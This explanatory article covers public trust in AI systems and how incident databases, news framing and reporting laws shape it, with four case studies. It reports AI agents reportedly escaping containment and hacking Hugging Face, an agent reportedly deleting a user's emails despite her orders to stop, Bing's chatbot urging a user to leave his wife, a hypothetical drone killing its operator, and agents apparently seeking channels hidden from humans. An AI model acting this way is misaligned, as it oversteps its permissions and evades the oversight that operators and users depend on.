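# Public trust in AI systems to stay within intended limits, and how reports of misbehaviour shape it

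## What it means to trust an AI system to keep to its limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software and drive cars, and the people responsible for them set limits on what each may do. A chatbot may be required to refuse requests for instructions on making a weapon. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, may be allowed to read a company's files but not to delete them. Most people cannot check whether a system keeps to such limits, so they judge it from their own use and from others' reports, including reports that a system did something it was not supposed to do.

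The concepts for studying that judgement predate chatbots. They come from management research on trust between colleagues, engineering research on autopilots and factory controllers, and research on how the public responds to accidents at places such as nuclear plants.

### Limits, trust and trustworthiness

The intended limits of a system are what its makers, its operators or the law allow it to do, whether or not it can do more. Recent papers express similar ideas in other terms. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) takes up a proposal by Arora and colleagues to set a "delegated-autonomy boundary" before anyone deploys an agent. This boundary defines what people may delegate to the agent, under what authority and with what oversight. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses Jacovi and colleagues' term "contracts" for explicit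 commitments made in advance, and equates trustworthiness with the capability to fulfil them. On either account, people need to know what a system's limits were to tell whether it crossed them.

A woman might let an AI assistant into her mailbox to sort messages and draft replies, but tell it to send nothing without asking her. The assistant is able to send mail, so only her instruction prevents it from doing so. In the first week she checks the sent folder every evening, and by the second month she has stopped. Her willingness to rely on the assistant without checking it each time is trust. Its trustworthiness is how reliably it waits for her approval. Her trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the assistant's trustworthiness, meaning she stopped checking because it had proved reliable and would start again if it became less so. If the assistant sends an email without asking, that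 is an incident, an event in which an AI system in use or under test crosses its intended limits or causes or nearly causes harm.

The emphasis on not checking goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. By the same reasoning, a user doesn't need to trust an assistant not to send mail if it has no technical means of doing so. The paper's definition is close to ordinary usage. In a survey of what trust means to African respondents, *Enriching Moral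 Perspectives on AI* (2025) records answers that describe it as accepting a result or advice "without superfluous questioning".

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on people and automated machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. So the number of people who use an AI product is only indirect evidence of how many trust it.

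In the same review, Lee and See distinguish overtrust, which is trusting a machine more than its abilities warrant, from distrust, which is trusting it less than they warrant. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

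Trust that matches a system's trustworthiness may still be unwarranted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers count trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who abandons a bad assistant because of a false story about it is right to distrust it, but only by luck. This condition is hard to meet for people who learn about AI mainly from the news, since their trust can follow the behaviour of systems only as closely as the reports do.

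### The system, the company and the government

The woman with the mailbox relies on the software, on the company behind it to have tested it and to tell her when it fails, and on the government to make the company do both. Research on public attitudes often does not separate these kinds of trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that the word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the studies focused on trust. The studies used the word for the reliability of a system, confidence in its developers and confidence in institutions. The review also found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI itself. A patient may accept a diagnostic program partly because she trusts the health service that uses it.

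People can trust an AI system, its maker and its regulator to different degrees. Lee and See cite workplace research in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether employees found it supportive and just. Similarly, a user might trust an AI assistant but not its maker, or doubt both but keep using the assistant because she expects a regulator to step in. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that trust in AI is possible only if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity. This is a moral claim about what trust should rest on, and it does not establish how much the average user thinks about those people.

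### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues identify three grounds for trusting someone: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a person may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it by the other party's past consistency, what third parties say about them, and whether their actions match their words. The three grounds can vary independently. For example, a mentor may be able and honest but have no attachment to a junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess her mistakes to him.

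Mayer and colleagues' account of trust needs some adjustment for software because it assumes a party whom others perceive as acting with a will of its own. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) finds that ability carries over reasonably well to AI, as functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily" with software. Lee and See replace ability with performance (what the machine does), integrity with process (how it operates and whether its methods suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why designers built it and whether its use stays within what they intended).

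An assistant that drafts a clumsy reply gives its user reason to doubt its ability. If it sends an excellent reply without permission, it may prove more capable than its owner thought, but it damages trust in its integrity, or in machine terms its process and purpose, because it used a method its user had ruled out for an end nobody had approved. If the company had promised that the assistant would always ask first, the company has also broken its word. A reader who thinks the software misread the instruction will doubt its ability as well. Much depends here on framing, the choice of what a report stresses and which words it uses for the same facts.

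Integrity may weigh heavily with the public. Mayer and colleagues propose that it matters most early in a relationship, before the parties know each other well, because people can learn about it second-hand. Their hypothesis is about people in organisations, but it also fits the position of someone who has read about AI agents and never used one.

### What people have to go on

People's own use of an AI system is their most direct evidence of whether it keeps to its limits, but they can learn little from it about rare failures, which they may never encounter or may not notice. Suppose a user opens an assistant ten times a day for a year, or 3,650 sessions. If the assistant crosses a limit once in 10,000 sessions, the user has about a 31% chance of encountering a failure that year. If it does so once in a million sessions, the chance is below half a percent.

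For the rest, the public depends on news, company advertising and friends, and fills the gaps with impressions. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like", and scored the answers for warmth, competence and human likeness. Those scores and the type of metaphor together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI, which is a good deal for a single open question but leaves most of the variation to other causes. People who likened AI to a thief trusted it less.

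Journalists can investigate more than their readers can. They can interview the user who complained, ask the company for its account, consult outside researchers and read the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report test results. They seldom have the record of what the system did unless the company or a user hands it over. Policymakers hear expert testimony and company briefings, and may have test results from government bodies. Some, unlike journalists, can also compel a company to produce records. But expert witnesses may disagree, and developers write their own system cards, so journalists and policymakers end up judging the company's integrity as well as the system's behaviour.

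### An accident as a signal

When people have little direct evidence, they treat an accident as evidence about what they have not seen. This idea comes from Paul Slovic, a psychologist of risk perception. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) argues that how serious an event becomes depends partly on what it portends. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everybody understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the danger and that worse will follow.

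They list events that could have this "signal value" and what people may infer from each. When officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding the risk. News that waste has leaked beyond a dump suggests that the managers are not in control. Regulators who try to reassure people by calling a contaminant a very low risk compared with others may look as if they do not care about those it will harm. In the scheme of Mayer and colleagues, these are doubts about integrity, ability and benevolence respectively, and all of them concern the people in charge more than the hazard.

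Signal value is part of a larger framework that Kasperson and colleagues built to explain why some events that experts rate as minor have large social effects. They borrowed the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. The mailbox example can illustrate the framework's steps.

When the assistant sends a letter without approval, that event produces signals, which at first reach only the woman and whoever received the letter. The signals then pass through what the framework calls stations: scientists, the institution that manages the risk, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues, and public agencies. Each station lets through only part of what it receives, interprets that part and sends on a new message. For example, the woman posts a picture of the letter but leaves out the six months in which nothing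 went wrong, and a reporter adds an expert's comment and a headline. Four features of the information flow affect the result: how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what images its words bring to mind.

Readers then respond by applying rules of thumb and their own values, talking to people like themselves, and deciding to tolerate the risk or act against it, for example by closing their accounts. Their actions can lead to lost sales, new rules or higher insurance costs, and other people react to those in turn. Kasperson and colleagues compare the spread to ripples from a stone in a pond. Their example is a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of it because of bacteria, worldwide consumption fell by more than 25% for all producers, including French rivals who had at first celebrated. AI researchers use the word "spillover"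 for a similar effect, in which one system's misbehaviour changes how people view other AI systems.

The response to an accident can also alter the danger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania released radioactivity that was unlikely to kill anyone. Afterwards, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest stages of operation. Public concern can as easily be too low as too high. In 1988, indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were well-documented hazards that drew relatively little interest.

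Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which events the public seizes on. Some later evidence supports parts of it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and their changes to it amplified the risk. A deeper difficulty is that Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for social processes to distort, whereas calibrated trust requires a trustworthiness that exists apart from what people think of it. How bad it is that an assistant sent a letter unasked may well depend on what people value, but how often it does so can be counted.

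### What one report proves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI assistants are each used in 100 million sessions. The first crosses a limit once in a million sessions, which leads to about 100 incidents. The second does so once in 10,000 sessions, which leads to about 10,000. The second is a hundred times worse, but a reader who sees one accurate newspaper report of an incident can't tell which of the two assistants was involved.

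A single press report of misbehaviour hardly helps a reader tell a better assistant from a worse one. Suppose the better one causes 100 incidents and the worse one 10,000, and one incident in 20 reaches the press. The better assistant then produces five reports on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. For the worse assistant, the chance is almost 100%. If a reader first thought the two equally likely, the report should raise the probability of the worse one only to 50.2%. The reader could tell them apart by the number of reports, five against 500, if newspapers printed them all, but editors have little reason to keep running stories about the same failure.

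How much one report reveals about an assistant's failure rate depends on how easily incidents come to light. If only one incident in 1,000 reaches the press, the better assistant has less than a 10% chance of producing any report, while the worse one is still almost certain to. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant was the worse one should raise that to about 91% after seeing a report. One report is therefore stronger evidence of a high failure rate when failures are hard to discover, and weaker evidence when millions of users are watching for them. A report may also explain how the failure happened. If it explains that only a written instruction kept the assistant from sending mail, every other customer with the same arrangement learns that it can fail.

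One true report disproves a claim that a failure cannot happen, and it counts heavily against a claim that the failure almost never happens. If the rate were really one in a billion sessions, as a company might claim, the chance of even one incident in 100 million sessions would be less than 10%. But one report can't show whether there were 100 incidents or 10,000. Somebody has to count the incidents and divide by the number of sessions to get the base rate, which is how often an incident happens per unit of use. Usually only the company has the figures to work it out.

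## How news reports become the record of AI failures

Two public databases collect AI incidents from many companies, and both rely mainly on news reports. Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with it. Its founder, Sean McGregor, counted 6,173 reports by May 2026 in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and sort its entries.

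### One break-in, two databases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI attributed it to its own models. The AI Incident Database covers these events in a single record, Incident 1604.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out how an article becomes a record. The submitter enters the article's title, author, date and full text. An editor then searches for an existing record of the event. If there is none, a new record requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in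 much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out the source's rhetoric and to use words like "reportedly" where the facts are unsettled, because the database records allegations and does not judge whether they are true. In the title of Incident 1604, OpenAI's models "reportedly" compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The editor inferred the incident's date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account of intruders moving through its systems over the weekend before it disclosed the intrusion.

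Editors add later articles about the same event to the existing record, along with lawsuits and official responses. Incident 1604 has 12 reports. One is a Reuters article of 28 July, which revealed that the agents had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs. The editors treated that compromise as part of the same event.

The OECD's monitor uses software, including language models, instead of editors of this kind. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service, Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models label each AI-related group as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. They do this once from a summary and again from the articles, and the monitor uses the most common label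 among the articles. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system picks by the standing of their outlets. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether any describes the same event. But the monitor adds articles to a record for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event.

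The coverage of the Hugging Face break-in lasted much longer than four days, and the OECD monitor opened four records for it in July. It added *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on 21 July and *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) on 25 July. A day later it added *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), whose title refers to the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. This third record dates the break-in to 22 July, although the second had correctly given 11 to 13 July. The monitor added the fourth, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), after the Modal Labs news. At the end of July, the other database listed one incident and the monitor listed four. The OECD may have merged its records since.

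### What a count of records measures

The number of records depends on how much people use AI systems, how often the systems fail per use, what share of the failures gets into the news, and how many records each reported failure produces. Only the failure rate bears on trustworthiness. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year use of an assistant doubles, its failure rate halves, and the press goes from covering one failure in twenty to covering one in ten. The number of records will double although the assistant has become twice as reliable. McGregor gives the real example of driverless cars, which are getting safer per mile while companies deploy more of them.

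Editors' interests affect the count too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 13 of the titles name Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-made videos around its election and searched back through the local press for cases that foreign media had ignored. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The database can also undercount incidents. It took in fewer reports in 2022, which the AI Incident Database attributes to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

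An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Measuring shares removes the effect of a general rise in AI news, but it can't show whether a theme's share fell because the failures became rarer, journalists lost interest or another theme grew.

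Some failures never enter the record. Atherton and McGregor expect the record to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, inside private organisations and in ordinary administration. A welfare office whose software wrongly rejects a few applicants a week may never make the news.

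The rules also exclude many cases in which an AI system exceeded its limits. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside testing, demonstrations of a weakness that nobody has exploited, and routine inconvenience. The monitor can log these as hazards, but only if they could plausibly lead to harm. Both therefore record harm more than disobedience, so neither shows how often AI agents ignore instructions.

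Atherton's list includes one case close to the mailbox example. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails and carried on despite her commands to stop. Yue is a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Her job makes the incident a good story, but the same thing could happen to an accountant without any newspaper hearing of it.

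### Which risks the news selects

If the records follow the news, it matters what the news covers. Two content analyses by the same team have measured this. The larger, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), drew on English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. The team found 163,314 links from suitable national outlets but could retrieve the text of only about a quarter, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the negative ones, which left 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

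About half of the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, mostly economic risks (such as job losses) and deception (especially in politics). About a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination. Smaller shares covered cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI (14.2%), unsafe content (8.3%), existential risks (7.2%) and environmental risks (1.9%). One article could count in several categories.

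These figures are rough. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and when GPT-4o classified the same ones, it scored only 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The team therefore kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases, which excluded the category for system and operational failures. As a result, the study reports how often the press wrote about AI taking jobs or ending the world, but not how often it wrote about AI systems malfunctioning.

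*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), another study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. It used a different set of seven categories, which GPT-4o applied much better, scoring 0.90 against 300 summaries that the researchers had classified. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the highest shares of the six countries, but it was not a leading topic in any of them. Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranged from 25.1% of articles in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa, and malicious use of AI from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

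Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use featured in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% from left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. The right-wing figures are based on only about 460 articles. The examples differed more than the percentages. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Under system failures, left-wing outlets wrote about crude guardrails that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI that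 might annihilate humankind.

Readers of the two kinds of outlet would form different ideas of what it means for an AI system to go wrong. But the studies draw on overlapping material, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also stop in October 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

### Where reporters learn of failures

Journalists often start from what companies tell them. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and newsrooms that now assign reporters to AI may work differently.

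The 12 reports attached to Incident 1604 show how news coverage can become less dependent on a company's own disclosures as a story develops. Three are posts by the companies involved, one from Hugging Face and two from OpenAI. Early articles in *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian* opened with what OpenAI had just revealed. Later articles drew on other sources. *The New York Times* used an outside start-up's report on the agents' behaviour, and then emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security months earlier. Hugging Face, the victim, had also gone public before OpenAI did. It had the skill to notice an AI agent in its systems and a reason to publish what it found, but the owner of an AI assistant may have neither.

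Companies vary a good deal in how willing they are to talk after an incident. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with their 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who had built the system, who had used it and who was harmed, then looked closely at the 48 in which editors had tagged a public response. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one.

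Richards and colleagues found that many incidents drew few or no formal responses, even when a large technology company had both built and run the system and responsibility was clear. The strongest demands for action, including calls for new laws, followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations got fuller responses than individual users did, for example a formal investigation where a user might get a blog post. The Hugging Face case fits that pattern, since one company had harmed another and OpenAI published two accounts. However, the database contains few responses and its editors depend on people to submit them, so the finding needs more research to confirm it.

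Richards and colleagues also discuss earlier researchers' complaint that news reports seldom contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. Aviation's accident databases, which inspired the AI Incident Database, can include that detail because specialist teams investigate the accidents.

### The dispute over alarm

Critics say that much AI reporting is alarmist. One of the best known, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that stories of machines turning on people feed panic and crowd out coverage of ordinary harms. On this view, fraud and biased decisions affect people now but get too little attention because editors prefer stories about machines with wills of their own.

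Defenders of the press answer that reporters expose failures that companies would not disclose. Allaham and colleagues make this case in both of their studies. They note that journalists are structurally independent of the firms, and they cite investigations into the Dutch child benefit scandal and into COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict reoffending. McGregor writes that companies might keep quiet because the records that would help engineers make a product safer also bear on the company's legal liability.

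The figures for 2022 to 2024 suggest that existential risk did not crowd out other concerns, at least in the volume of coverage. It appeared in about one article in 14, less often than job losses, deception, privacy or discrimination. It was somewhat more common in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). But these figures only count articles, and one front-page article about extinction may influence opinion more than ten about privacy further back. They also don't measure whether readers panicked.

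Weiss-Blatt and her opponents are partly arguing about different things. She objects mainly to how reports are framed, while they defend reporting because it reveals facts that would otherwise stay hidden. A report can reveal such facts even if its framing is poor. The monitor's "Skynet Day" record has an alarmist title and the wrong date, but the break-in it describes really happened. The companies announced the break-in themselves, so reporters didn't have to uncover it. *The New York Times* added that warnings had been ignored, which matters more for judging OpenAI's integrity than for judging its software.

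### Duties to report to the authorities

Laws now require some developers to report incidents whether or not a journalist finds out. The three main laws differ in whom they cover and how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights law. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, must tell national authorities within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, and sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure is badly disrupted. The EU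 has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises such a risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. Developers might therefore not have to report a break-in at another company that injures nobody. New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to the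 largest developers, takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline.

These duties should reveal some failures that the press would miss, such as a serious one inside a laboratory. They will not produce base rates, because none of the laws requires developers to report the number of sessions or tasks alongside their incidents. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to compare companies. The duties also have high thresholds, so they do not cover the most common failures, such as an assistant sending an email without asking.

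Researchers have proposed broader reporting systems. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and setting up an agency to investigate incidents. Citizens' reports could catch small failures, and investigators could supply the technical detail that news stories lack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports, though insurers would also need figures on how much the AI systems are used.

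## Four widely told stories and what checking them found

The next four stories spread through news outlets and social media between 2017 and 2026, without any reporting duty bringing them to light. Each seemed to show AI systems escaping human control. Facebook's researchers ran a real experiment, but the press misdescribed it. A columnist did have the disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot that he wrote about. The story of a US Air Force drone killing its operator described a hypothetical scenario. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people appear to have written or steered much of the most alarming material.

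### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

At the end of July 2017, newspapers in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system after its chatbots invented a language of their own. The chatbots came from a research project on bargaining, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built programs that negotiated in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each program had private values for the items, adding up to ten points, and both scored nothing if their final accounts of the deal conflicted. The team first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had one program practise against another and rewarded it for the points it won.

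The reward depended only on the deal, so when both programs learned from this practice, their messages drifted away from ordinary English. The researchers therefore let only one program learn and regularly gave it more training on human dialogue. They described both measures in their June paper, about six weeks before the headlines about a shutdown.

The phrase that caused the trouble came from Facebook, which wrote in its announcement of 14 June that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, later compared this language to shorthand in which a program might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item.

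Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), a reprint of an investigation by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces how the claim changed. On 14 July, Fast Company's design website reported that Facebook had chosen to make its bots use plain English. The same article also gave a more dramatic version, in which the researchers realised that their bots were chattering in a new language and then "they stopped it." Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated that version.

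On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the garbled dialogue from that article and compared the episode to Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. IANS also said the supposed shutdown came days after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly about AI, although Facebook had published the research more than a month before the quarrel.

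On 31 July, Batra called the coverage irresponsible and explained that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. Corrections soon followed, including The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) on 1 August. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. He also said the team had stopped some experiments to fix the language problem, so the press had some basis for the word "stopped", but it added the fear.

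Some corrections repeated part of the error. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), an IANS report of Batra's complaint, still described Facebook as having shut down a system. In WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017), a technology correspondent said Facebook had shut the bots down because they failed to negotiate, but Facebook had reported that its best program bargained about as well as people did.

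### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, spent two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. His column, which also appeared as The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), reported that the chatbot called itself Sydney and told him about its fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. The chatbot also wrote that it wanted to break the rules Microsoft and OpenAI had set for it, said it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife.

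*The New York Times* published the whole transcript, so anyone could see what Roose had typed. According to Fortune (2023), the conversation began with milder topics, such as inappropriate requests from users. Roose then asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people repress. The chatbot described its dark fantasies in answer to that question and his follow-ups. Roose told readers that he had steered the chatbot away from ordinary searches and prodded it to describe its darkest wishes.

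His questions do less to explain the chatbot's declaration of love. He had told the chatbot that he liked and trusted it, and had pressed it for a secret it had offered to tell him, but he had not asked for romance.

An essay published by the AI Incident Database compares the exchange to improvised theatre, in which actors accept a partner's premise and build on it. A chatbot similarly continues the text it is given, which here included instructions from Microsoft that Roose could not see and that introduced the name Sydney. On this reading, the fantasies are poor evidence that the chatbot wanted anything, but they are still good evidence that it exceeded its intended limits, because Microsoft did not intend its search engine to tell users to leave their spouses.

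Other users had similar experiences without asking Roose's questions. GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, ran an NPR report that the chatbot had called another technology reporter, Matt O'Brien, evil and compared him to Hitler. The chatbot turned hostile after he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down for giving inaccurate answers. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the February launch.

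Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone". On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a later post it attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" and admitted that its internal testing would not typically find such long, intricate chats.

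The 1% figure shows that few users had conversations as long as Roose's, but a base rate would also require knowing how many of those conversations went wrong. Many testers asked for longer chats, and Neowin (2023) reported that by 8 March Microsoft had raised the limits to 10 exchanges per session and 120 per day.

The story's central facts were true, so nobody had to retract it. But someone who read only the headline would have learned that Roose was deeply frightened without learning what he had asked.

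### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a London conference hosted by the Royal Aeronautical Society, which published a summary of the talks. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the passage that spread, in which Hamilton described a simulated test where an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. He said the operator sometimes refused permission, which kept the drone from its task, so the drone killed the operator. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton added that after the drone was trained not to do this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

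The story illustrates a common worry about AI, that a system trained to pursue a goal will remove any obstacle to it, including human supervision. It also seemed well sourced, since a professional society was reporting the words of the officer in charge of testing.

News outlets reported on the summary on Thursday 1 June. The next day the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek separately denied that the service had run any such simulation.

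This correction was fast and came from the original source, but it could not replace every copy of the claim. The War Zone added it to its article as an update. Vice rewrote the opening of its article, but the page's web address still contains the claim that a drone killed its operator in a simulated test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* examined a tweet with a screenshot of the Society's earlier summary. Amending the Society's own page would not change that screenshot.

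The main evidence for the retraction is the word of Hamilton and the Air Force, who both had reasons to want the story dropped. The evidence for the original claim was even weaker, because it was only a second-hand summary of a speech by Hamilton, who disowned it.

Hamilton retracted his claim that the event had happened but stood by the warning, adding that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. Stratton and Kehrt, who later retold the story for the War Horse, a military news site, observed that his comments did not rule out such a scenario. That is a fair reading, but a thought experiment can only show that a failure is conceivable, not how any actual drone behaves.

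### Moltbook, early 2026

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post and people can only read. Around the end of January 2026, users of other social networks began sharing screenshots in which its agents appeared to want encrypted channels where humans could not observe them. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, collected the reactions. One technology site reported that an AI was calling on others to invent a secret language. Musk said this was "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control.

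Harlan Stewart looked into the most viral screenshots about private communication. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so he had no obvious motive for playing the story down. Kahn reports that two of the screenshots were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart told The Verge, for its article *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that people seemed to have written, or at least directed, some of the viral posts.

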